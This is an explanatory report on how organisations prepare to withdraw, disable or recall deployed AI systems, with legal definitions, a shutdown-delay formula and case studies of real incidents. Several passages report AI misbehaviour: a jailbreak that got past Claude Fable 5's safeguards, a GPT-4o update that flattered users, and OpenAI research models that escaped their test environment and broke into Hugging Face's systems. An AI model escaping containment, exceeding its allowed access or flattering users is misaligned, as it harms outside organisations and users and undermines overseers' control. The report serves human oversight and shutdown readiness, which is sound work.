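# Being ready to withdraw, disable or recall a deployed AI system

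## What it means to withdraw, disable or recall an AI system

Organisations sometimes have to take an AI system out of use after people have begun to rely on it. The system may be giving false or abusive answers, an update may have broken it, outsiders may have found a way to misuse it, or a government may have ordered it shut down. Preparing for this is a branch of incident response, which cybersecurity teams developed to deal with break-ins and outages. Organisations need to prepare even if they test a system before release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) explain that tests cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model, and that users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to other software.

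Withdrawing, disabling and recalling an AI system differ mainly in who is still using it afterwards, though people often don't distinguish the words. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it to anyone else. Disabling it means stopping it from working where it is already in use. Recalling it means getting it back from those who have it, or having it taken out of service or disabled where it is.

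### One assistant and its parts

A parcel company might have a chat assistant on its website that tells customers where their parcels are and can book new deliveries. The company pays an AI laboratory for access to the language model that writes the replies. The laboratory is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. The parcel company is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work. One company can be both. Under the EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, a firm is also a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. So the parcel company may well be the provider of the assistant, while the laboratory provides only the model inside it.

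The lowest layer of the system is the model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The weights do nothing until a program loads them onto computers and accepts requests at a network address called the serving endpoint, which usually handles requests from many other businesses too. With each request, the parcel company's software sends a prompt, a block of standing instructions about how to treat customers, along with settings such as the model version and the maximum length of a reply. The assistant uses one tool to read the tracking database and another to book deliveries. Each tool needs a credential, the key that the database checks before it responds. The application around these parts includes the chat window, the record of the conversation, and the button that passes a customer to a member of staff.

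Other organisations may also have access to the system. Cloud companies resell the laboratory's model on their own terms. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, for example, set their own retirement schedules for Anthropic's Claude models (TecAdmin, *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027*, 2026). The parcel company may also have let franchisees use its assistant.

Someone can intervene at each part, and some interventions reach much further than others. If the parcel company revokes the credential for the booking tool, the assistant can still talk but can no longer book anything. Taking down the chat window stops only this assistant. If the laboratory closes the endpoint, every business that calls the model there loses access at once, including those with no complaint. Deleting the weights removes only the copies that the laboratory holds.

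In January 2024, a real assistant of this kind, the chatbot of the parcel carrier DPD, swore at a customer. DPD blamed an error after a system update and said that "the AI element was immediately disabled" (Fortune, 2024). In the fuller version of the statement, published in TechInformed, DPD mentioned that it ran human customer service alongside the AI element. DPD had therefore switched off the language model inside the chat, and customers could still reach human staff. DPD did not specify in the statement how quickly it had disabled the AI element.

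### Changing a setting and releasing new software

A setting is a value that the running software looks up, such as the text of the prompt, the name of the model version, or whether the chat may call the model at all. When someone edits the value, the software behaves differently the next time it looks the value up, which can take seconds if the engineers built it that way. Releasing new software takes longer because engineers have to change the code or the model, build a new version, test it and release it, usually to a few machines before the rest. Repeating this process to make a change take effect is called a redeployment.

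A setting can only do what somebody planned for. If nobody wrote the yes-or-no entry into the parcel assistant, turning the assistant off through its own software requires new code and therefore a redeployment. An off switch, in the strict sense, is a control that disables all or part of a system while it runs, without a redeployment.

OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT service, had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT sends with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24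 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new faults. Willison (2025) published the replacement prompt, which told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and added that OpenAI had confirmed it was a temporary workaround. The new prompt improved the faulty version's behaviour somewhat but did not disable it, and it kept answering users until the previous version had replaced it.

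A rollback restores an earlier version of either the software or its configuration. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, a 2025 analysis of outages and faults, reports that engineers dealt with 8.9% of the incidents by returning to an older build of the code or of a software library, and with 6.3% by undoing a bad configuration. Together that is 15.2%, which suggests that going back is not always an option. Rollback helps when a recent change caused the trouble. If the fault has been in the model since its launch, there may be no good version to return to.

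### The legal meanings

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall, but not disabling. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market", which means being supplied for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers already have it.

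The Act does not define "disable" separately. The word appears in the definition of recall and again as a separate option in Article 20, which lists what the provider of a high-risk system must do on finding that the system breaks the Act's rules. High-risk systems are those the Act singles out for stricter treatment, such as software that screens job applicants. A parcel assistant would normally not be one. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

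The overlap comes from a change to the definition of recall. Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* reproduces the Commission's original proposal, in which recall meant only returning a system to its provider. That works for a physical product, but a model that runs on the provider's own computers cannot be returned. The final text added taking a system out of service and disabling it. The marked-up version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

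One workable reading treats withdrawing, disabling and recalling as different actions. A provider withdraws a system by preventing new users from starting, and disables it by stopping existing use through controls the provider can reach itself, such as closing an endpoint or cutting off a customer's access. To recall copies that others hold, the provider needs them to act or needs access to their installations. If a model runs only at the provider's endpoint, closing that endpoint both withdraws and disables it. If deployers run their own copies, withdrawing the model does not disable those copies.

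Both legal definitions depend on what a measure aims to achieve, not on whether it succeeds. A provider that asks every deployer to delete a system has recalled it in the Act's sense even if half of them ignore the message, so a recalled system may still be in use. The Act's definition of recall covers systems made available to deployers, and its definition of deployer excludes people who use a system privately. On a literal reading, removing an AI application from private phones would therefore not be a recall, although most people would call it one.

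### Rollback, retirement and pauses in training

After a rollback, the service keeps running with an earlier version. Whether a system is off therefore depends on whether "system" refers to the version or the service.

Planned retirement ends in the same technical state as disabling. Google Cloud describes a retired model as permanently deactivated after its retirement date, and a request that names it typically returns an error. But with a planned retirement, deployers can see the date in advance and move their work to a successor. TecAdmin's calendar, for instance, gives a tentative date of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and names the model that Anthropic recommends in its place. By contrast, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable two models three days after their launch. Handling retirements smoothly shows that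 a company can close an endpoint, but not that it can do so immediately, when its customers have not prepared.

Pausing training is different from withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system. Training produces new weights or alters old ones, while the deployed system works from a finished copy, so a laboratory can stop all its training runs and the parcel assistant will answer exactly as before. Cancelling a release also does not affect deployed systems. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its newest model after internal testing showed that it did not meet safety standards, as reported in AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The public had never had access to the model, so OpenAI had nothing to withdraw.

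### Cases that strain the definitions

A provider can partially withdraw a model by closing it to new customers only. Microsoft does this as a routine stage in the life of the models it hosts, and labels them "Deprecated". Existing customers can keep using a deprecated model and even create new deployments of it. Microsoft applies the rule by subscription, so a company that opens a second subscription counts as a new customer under that one. This kind of withdrawal disables nothing. If the parcel company is an existing customer, its assistant keeps running, and the number of running copies may still grow. The measure is a sensible way to wind a product down, but it would be close to useless as a response to a dangerous fault.

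A silent rollback, in which the provider replaces a model with an older version without telling deployers, is harder to classify. If the laboratory finds a fault and points the model's name at last month's version, the parcel assistant still answers. The faulty version has been both withdrawn and disabled, provided there is no other way to reach it, but the service has been neither. Providers can already redirect requests this way, at least from older models to newer ones. Google automatically routes requests for its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the newer 3.6 Flash. It announces this in its release notes, but the deployer's software receives an ordinary reply and no error.

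The damage comes from not telling the parcel company about the switch. It wrote and tested its prompt against one version and now has an older one, perhaps with faults that the newer version had fixed. Some substitutions break things outright. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a replacement with a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), where prompts above the new limit stop working. For a high-risk system, the duty to inform deployers would rule out an unannounced switch anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI made the opposite switch, from an old version to a new one, without announcing it, and later counted that among its mistakes.

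A company can close the hosted demonstration of a model that developers have already downloaded. Gemma is a Google model that developers can download and run on their own machines. In the autumn of 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented criminal allegations against her, and on 31 October Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat reports that Google's stated reason was "to prevent confusion" and that Gemma stayed available through Google's programming interface. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by the senator's office, quotes at length her reply that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained".

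She was right on that point. Google had closed one application but still supplied the model, so it had not withdrawn it, and the copies on other people's computers worked as before. Whether the step was inadequate depends on its purpose. Closing a demonstration does keep the general public from mistaking a developer's tool for a source of facts, but it could not have stopped the model's output everywhere. The letter also demands that Google shut its models down completely until it can control them. Google could do that at its own endpoints, but the only option left for the downloaded copies was a recall, which depends on finding the people who have them.

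### From a single restriction to full shutdown

Most problems with a deployed system call for a response short of switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, at a research group called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the first detailed account of these intermediate steps in a 2023 paper, which calls them deployment corrections. Their list of twenty corrections, in five groups, draws heavily on an appendix by Shevlane and colleagues from the same year. The last column below applies each group to the parcel assistant.

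| Group | Measures that O'Brien and colleagues list | For the parcel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking named users or groups; keeping access only for an approved list | The laboratory cuts off an abusive account and leaves the parcel company alone |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on end users, on applications | Each customer may ask ten questions an hour |
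| Capability or feature restrictions | Smaller context window, session resets, no fine-tuning (further training by customers), output filters, removal of dangerous capabilities, limits on autonomy and on how many users one instance deals with | A filter blocks replies that contain abuse |
| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools | The assistant tracks parcels but cannot book deliveries |
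| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, decommissioning, a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it | Every chat goes to a member of staff |

A company can combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a developer raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and people then use the model to run a political destabilisation campaign. The security team restores the old limit for most customers for several months while it identifies the culprits. Everyone can still use the model, and safety-critical customers on a pre-approved list, such as emergency services, keep the higher limit.

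The shutdown group covers more than any of the legal terms. Removal from the market may include earlier versions if nobody can tell whether they share the fault. Decommissioning destroys the model's data or hardware, so it cannot be reversed. The ban on redeployment restricts the model's return to use, which the Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal do not cover.

The paper places the list within a four-stage process taken from incident-handling guidance by NIST, the US standards institute. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, writes a response plan that states who decides, and agrees on a fallback with customers. During monitoring, the developer gathers evidence from usage data, outside reports and repeated tests, and sorts real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer makes the correction,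 warns authorities and helps customers whose work depends on the model. The paper separates containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which repairs the cause. For example, closing one misuser's account takes a moment, whereas retraining the model so that nobody can repeat the misuse may take a long time. Recovery includes testing the repair, deciding whether the model may return, telling customers and reviewing why nobody caught the problem earlier.

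The paper proposes a design and uses hypothetical scenarios rather than measured cases. It covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but excludes downloadable models because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and the paper notes that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build on it. It predicted that companies would become more reluctant to withdraw models as they became embedded in other products, and that concern has held up.

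Later work has mostly filled in parts of this design. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers the engineering that the 2023 paper left aside. It identifies a need for ways to shut a model down with less disruption to the services built on it. It also notes that withdrawing a model conflicts with researchers' need for models that stay the same, since a study cannot be repeated on a model that is no longer available. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the corrections in a wider plan of overlapping defences and makes them depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging.

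Some of the same measures now appear in company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, which lists rolling back a model or ending its availability as possible responses to misuse. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses "off-switch" to mean a set of documented procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, deprecating a version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. This meaning is much broader than a control that someone can press, and a company could document all four procedures without having such a control.

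O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers. The most practical addition is the proposal in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) for separate playbooks by role. Deployers would isolate compromised connections, disable the affected application and coordinate with the provider, while providers would close endpoints, revoke access or return to a model version known to be safe. The parcel company can therefore take down its own assistant without waiting for the laboratory. It should make sure it is able to, because the laboratory may see no reason to act over one company's assistant.

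### What readiness consists of

Readiness means having a switch, someone allowed to use it, instructions, knowledge of where the system runs, and a fallback before anything goes wrong. The switch has to work while the assistant is running and without a new release. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also requires, as a design constraint, that no technical or operational dependency prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. Someone on duty must have permission to use the switch, including at night when the people who would normally decide are asleep.

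That person also needs a runbook, a set of written steps for this specific operation on this system, because the engineer who built the assistant may have left the company. Both the laboratory and the parcel company need to know everywhere the system runs, including through resellers and on franchisees' websites. They also need a notification list, a maintained record of whom to tell and how to reach them.

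The fallback is whatever does the work once the system is off, such as an older model, a simple tracking page or a person. DPD's fallback was its human customer service staff. A parcel company that had let its customer service staff go would have to choose between keeping a chatbot that swears at customers and leaving customers with no one to answer them.

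## How long it takes to switch a system off

Time to disable is the time from the first usable warning until someone has confirmed that the last running copy is off. It is the sum of five intervals. Noticing starts with the first usable warning and ends when somebody who can start a response understands that something is wrong. Deciding lasts until a person with the authority gives the order. Acting is carrying out the order, for instance by changing a setting or starting a rollback. Spreading is the time the change takes to reach every server, since the many machines behind a large service rarely all pick up a change at once. Confirming is checking that no copy still responds.

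The harm done during the delay is roughly the rate of harm, r, multiplied by this sum:

harm ≈ r × (noticing + deciding + acting + spreading + confirming)

Suppose the parcel company's assistant handles 200 chats an hour and swears at one customer in fifty, so r is four abusive replies an hour. The person on duty takes 30 minutes to see the first complaint and two hours to find a manager willing to decide. Changing the setting takes one minute, the servers take another four to apply it, and a colleague spends ten minutes checking. The total is 165 minutes, in which the assistant sends about eleven abusive replies. An instant off switch would save five minutes, or a third of one reply. Letting the person on duty decide within ten minutes would save 110 minutes, or about seven replies.

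The formula slightly overstates the harm at the end. Fewer and fewer servers cause harm as the change spreads, and the time spent confirming adds none if every copy is off. Confirmation time still belongs in the sum because an overlooked copy keeps doing harm until somebody looks for it. The rate of harm can also rise if more people learn how to misuse a model, or fall if engineers apply a partial fix. The formula then has to multiply each period by its own rate.

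The shutdown time is measured from the first usable warning, so it excludes any earlier harm, however long the fault has existed. The formula also works much better for harms that accumulate, such as abusive replies, than for a single irreversible event, such as a successful attack on a hospital. For such an event, the important quantity is the chance that it happens before the system is off.

### Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026

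Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic supplied only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards) and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the US Treasury Secretary on Thursday 11 June. On Friday the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time (used for all times given for that day), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

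The directive prohibited access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to the "deemed export" standard, under which giving a foreign national access to the model counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, so Anthropic would have had to identify which of its users, including its own staff, were US citizens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

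Business customers made the separation harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that such controls can also cover requests from a customer's internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of people it didn't deal with directly. The directive threatened criminal and civil penalties, so a filter that let some foreign nationals through was a poor option. Anthropic could turn the model off for everyone, but not for only the group the order named.

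Anthropic spent some of the evening working out what the government wanted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter was coming. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei read the letter, realised it effectively meant taking the models offline, and called back that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

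Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, judging by the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, could still use Fable at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model "hi" about once a minute. The last answer came just before 9:58 pm and the first error at 9:59 pm, 69 minutes after the notice and 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive.

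The 69-minute delay after Anthropic's notice may be the time the change needed to spread, or Anthropic may have posted the notice before it began cutting off access for programs like Willison's. Either way, a customer who took the notice as confirmation that access had ended would have been wrong for more than an hour. A company that had to keep its foreign staff from using Fable would have needed to test for itself whether it still worked.

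Willison's script tested only one account, and only through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. His result is probably typical, since Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan both report that access ended by about 10 pm. But it does not show when the last server stopped, or when the cloud companies that also offered Fable cut off their customers. Disabling Fable completely probably took longer than the 4 hours and 38 minutes between the written order and this one customer's first error.

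### What customers saw

Willison's program received error 404, the code that web services return when they cannot find what a request asks for, along with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8" and a link to Anthropic's statement. Anthropic's other models kept running, but the company did not redirect his requests to one of them. API customers had to change the model's name in their own software, unless they had already written code to switch models after an error. Without such code, a program running unattended would have failed.

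In India it was already Saturday morning. NDTV quotes Ashish Tandon, head of the security company Indusface, complaining that teams there had lost access "with no warning and no recourse". Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search for every tool that could still call the two models, including tools that automatically adopt the latest version, and to record when they suspended access and what they used instead.

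IsDown (2026), which collects companies' status notices, lists raised error rates on Opus 4.8, the suggested replacement, at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's first error. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives their duration as 12 minutes. A rush of customers leaving Fable could explain the errors, but Anthropic's notice gave no cause, and IsDown also lists a similar fault on Opus 4.8 earlier that week. Such a rush is still worth planning for, because switching off a popular model sends all its customers to the same fallback within minutes.

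### Where the 90 minutes came from

Several reports mention that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which is the time the government allowed, by one side's account, and not how long the shutdown took. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, hours before the written directive, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without further details. Fortune (2026) also attributes the figure to a source familiar with Anthropic. NDTV says the models effectively disappeared within that window, but the deadline would have been 2:30 pm, and Willison was still getting answers almost seven and a half hours after that.

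*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which Politico first published, gives two conflicting accounts of the afternoon. A senior White House official describes hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, while a person close to the company says there was no begging, only a declared deadline. Both accounts put the argument before the directive, which changes when the timing should start. Willison's first error came almost nine hours after the 1 pm call, and the written order arrived 4 hours and 21 minutes into that period.

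Amazon's report to Anthropic came earlier still, but whether it was a usable warning depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the same models could check it. If the result is right, r was close to zero and the delay did very little harm. Administration officials thought the danger was real and, according to the Politico report, had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. This dispute is about r, so measuring the delay cannot settle it.

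### Getting Fable back

Anthropic took almost 19 days to restore what it had switched off in an evening. It sent engineers to Washington. According to a US official cited by Axios, two agencies there judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable's users receive a notice and Opus 4.8 automatically handles the request instead. In June, customers had to arrange such a fallback themselves.

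The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards. If restoring access through the cloud companies took separate steps, cutting it off there may have too.

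### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on the Friday. No government ordered the company to undo the update, so it had to notice the problem and decide for itself. It then changed the model's prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took a day, about as long as the release had taken.

Most of the delay was spent noticing the problem, which became clear only after OpenAI had watched early usage and user feedback for two days. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its formal tests looked good and the people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. The delay could be measured from the testers' concerns, although these were so vague that they were barely usable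 as a warning. A test for flattery would have made the warning more usable, but OpenAI did not have one.

Even a small risk per person mattered because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. As a hypothetical example, if the update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of those users each week, that would be 5,000 people a week, or about 30 an hour, and nearly 2,900 over the four days from Friday to Tuesday.

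The prompt change reduced r before the rollback was ready. OpenAI says the change was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but gives no figure for its effect. If it halved the invented rate above for the last day and a half, it spared about 540 people.

The rollback was slower than Anthropic's cut-off partly because OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT working while the old version replaced the new one. Anthropic only had to refuse requests for Fable, and its customers had to cope with the gap. OpenAI could presumably have made GPT-4o unavailable much sooner, but then everyone using it would have lost their assistant or moved to another model at once. Few people would have thought that disruption justified for a model that flattered users too much. If the fault were more dangerous, taking a day to replace the model carefully would be hard to defend unless a quicker measure had already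 stopped most of the harm.

### OpenAI's internal research model, 19 to 29 July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account of its response, gives the date of each step of the shutdown.

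A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 17:37, five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the evaluation runs in progress. By 20 July they had blocked new runs of that evaluation. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using this family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce answers) related to the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been getting little traffic and which the earlier count had missed.

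The ten days from first alert to last checkpoint include the time OpenAI took to decide what to switch off, as well as the time it took to do it. On 19 July the responders had no reason to connect the alert with the break-in at Hugging Face. They found evidence of the connection on 20 July, and over the following days OpenAI expanded the planned shutdown from one evaluation to a whole family of models and their training. It had stopped the evaluation within hours of the alert. The steps of 23 and 25 July are harder to reconcile. Either some work on the model continued after staff had reported the workloads shut down, or the second step covered work that the first had left out.

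The response time could also be measured from well before 19 July, since OpenAI had received related alerts from 27 June onwards and had let the evaluations continue.

Nobody outside OpenAI was using this model, which limits what the case can show about public products. According to the report, the incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not have to warn customers, provide a fallback, or ask a cloud company to shut down a resold copy. With a public model, each of those tasks would have added work, and the prospect of lost revenue and angry customers might have slowed the decision.

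Some parts of a shutdown may be easier with a public product, though. Its users normally reach it through a few serving endpoints that the provider already monitors and can close, whereas a research model may be running in many separate experiments under different teams. So the ten days are neither a minimum nor a maximum for a public model. The case does show that a company that owns all the machines and has no customers to consider can still miss a running copy after reporting a family of models shut down.

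### The three cases on one clock

The table matches the published times to the five intervals. Where a source gives one combined time for several intervals, the table shows it as a single time.

| | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's research model, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Written directive, 5:21 pm on 12 June | Update reaches all users, Friday 25 April | Alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July |
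| Noticing | None, as the order was itself the warning | About two days | Within the 5 hours 34 minutes before responders began stopping runs |
| Deciding | Within the 3 hours 29 minutes before the status notice | Some time on Sunday 27 April | Same 5 hours 34 minutes for the first runs; later decisions widened the target |
| Acting | Start not published | Prompt change late on Sunday; rollback begun on Monday | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July, in steps until 29 July |
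| Spreading | Possibly the 69 minutes between the notice and Willison's first error | Around 24 hours for the rollback | Evaluation blocked by 20 July; workloads reported shut down by 23 July |
| Confirming | No published time for the last copy | OpenAI reported on 2 May that all GPT-4o traffic used the older version | One more checkpoint found and shut down on 29 July |
| Time covered | 4 hours 38 minutes, to one customer's first error | About four days, to the end of the rollback | Ten days, to the last checkpoint found |

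The times in the bottom row cover different intervals, so they don't rank the companies by speed. Fable's time runs from an order to one customer's error, which leaves out the time spent noticing the problem and much of the time spent deciding what to do. OpenAI's 2025 time would be less than a day if it ran from the Sunday, when the company had already concluded that the update was unacceptable, to the prompt change. There are also only three cases, and in two of them most of the published times come from the company responsible for the system.

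The times are more informative within each case than between cases. In 2025, OpenAI took two days to find out that something was wrong, and a faster way of replacing the model could then have saved up to a day. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped the first runs within hours, but the last checkpoint took until the tenth day because nobody had known to look for it. For Fable, up to three and a half hours passed between the directive and the notice, and the public record does not show how this time was divided between legal questions and engineering. Anthropic could find out if its staff recorded when they gave the order and when they made the change. Any organisation that wants to know which of its five intervals is slowest needs six times: when the first warning came, when someone understood it, when staff gave the order, when they made the change, when the last server changed, and when staff did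 the final check.

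## When switching off requires a deployment that no one will run

In the parcel company's 165-minute shutdown, carrying out the order took one minute because the person on duty could switch the assistant off by changing a setting. Without that setting, the company would have had to redeploy the website, which can take days. An engineer in a hurry to launch may write the call to the language model straight into the website's code and leave the setting out. The assistant works just as well this way, so nobody notices that the setting is missing until the assistant starts swearing and has to be switched off.

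### What else the release carries

An emergency release rarely contains only the emergency change, because engineers normally build from the shared code, which includes everything added since the last release. If that release was five weeks ago, removing the assistant might also launch a new payment page and a new way of storing addresses, neither of which anyone has finished testing. Engineers can avoid this by removing the assistant from the exact version now running, but only if they know which version that is and can still build it.

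Builds can stop working even when nobody changes the code. They usually download software libraries from other organisations, and a library may disappear, or a password the build needs may expire. Someone notices within hours if the company releases its website every day, but if the last release was a year ago, the person on duty finds out while trying to remove the assistant. By then, the engineer who knew how to repair the build may have left.

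Management may also have declared a release freeze, a period when nobody may release software because an outage would be especially costly. A parcel company has good reason to declare one in December, which is also when the most customers use its assistant. A fault would therefore do the most harm when staff need a special exemption to remove it.

Engineers at Microsoft mostly avoided changing code during incidents because it was slow. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers faults in the company's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They ended another 7.6% by adding or disabling a feature through configuration. Incidents in the AI services took 72% longer on average to bring under control than incidents in Microsoft's other services,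 where improvised quick fixes worked far more often. Most of the serious AI incidents were slow service or failed deployments, so the figures reflect how engineers work under time pressure and don't measure how long it takes to switch off a harmful model.

Apple did disable an AI feature by shipping software. Its iPhones condensed news alerts into short summaries, and Willison (2024) reported in mid-December that one summary had turned a BBC headline into a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. In early January, Apple promised a software update "in the coming weeks" that would label the summaries more clearly, according to Computing's *Apple shelves misleading AI news alert feature*. It then decided to remove summaries for news and entertainment apps instead. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple's statement that they would be unavailable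 in the latest beta, or test version, of its phone software, iOS 18.3. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that the update also added a warning in the settings and put the remaining summaries in italics.

The first beta without the news summaries therefore came about a month after the BBC's complaint, and at that point only beta testers had the change. Willison understood that the model ran on the phone. If so, Apple could not have stopped it by closing an endpoint, as Anthropic did with Fable. But Apple spent part of the month planning to keep the summaries and label them, so the release process explains only some of the delay. Apple may also have had a faster control that it chose not to use.

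### The argument for leaving the system on

A team can have every part of this problem and still do the release. The claim that nobody will do it rests on an argument:

1. Stopping the system requires a release.
2. The release may break something else.
3. Whoever runs the release takes the blame for what it breaks, while many people each bear a little of the harm of waiting.
4. So the person on duty waits, and the system stays on.

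Stopping the system often does not require a release. The parcel company could revoke the key with which its website calls the model, block the network connection between them, or shut down the web servers. These are safe only if the rest of the software can handle the interruption. If the website waits for the model's reply before it shows a page, revoking the key could stop every customer from tracking a parcel. If nobody has ever tried revoking it, the person on duty would be replacing one risky change with another. The weaker argument that still holds is that every available way of stopping the system carries a risk that nobody has measured.

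The claim about blame has the least evidence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists 35 ways a control can fail. In one, the person in charge knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it. In another, everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. The researchers had a language model generate about 250 scenarios and a second instance of the model condense them into these types, which they describe as candidates. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds a psychological reason: managers who have staked money and reputation on a system find it harder to admit it should go offline. This is plausible, but a count of real cases in which someone held back would be much more convincing.

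Even someone who isn't timid or self-interested, and cares only about the total cost to the company and its customers, may decide to wait.

### One hour with and without a switch

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender uses an AI system to approve loans, and an alarm suggests it has begun approving fraudulent ones. There is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, and if it is, the system does $3 million of harm an hour. Stopping the system causes an outage that loses $200,000 of business an hour. If stopping it requires a software release, there is also a 10% chance that the release causes a failure costing $5 million. The person on duty considers the losses over the next hour.

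| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | 20% × $3,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Switch it off with a setting | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Switch it off with a release | $200,000 + 10% × $5,000,000 | $700,000 |

The lender should switch the system off if it can do so by changing a setting, even though the alarm is probably false, but it should wait if switching off requires a new release. The alarm is equally worrying in both cases, and not having the setting costs the lender an expected $400,000 in that hour.

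In general, stopping is the cheaper choice when

q × H > C + p × F

where q is the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm if it is, C the cost of the outage, p the chance that the release fails and F the cost of that failure. With the setting, p is zero and the lender should act on any alarm that is more than about 7% likely to be real. With the release, the threshold rises to about 23%. So the lender ignores every alarm between 7% and 23%, and the early signs of a serious fault may well fall in that range, because nobody has had time to check them.

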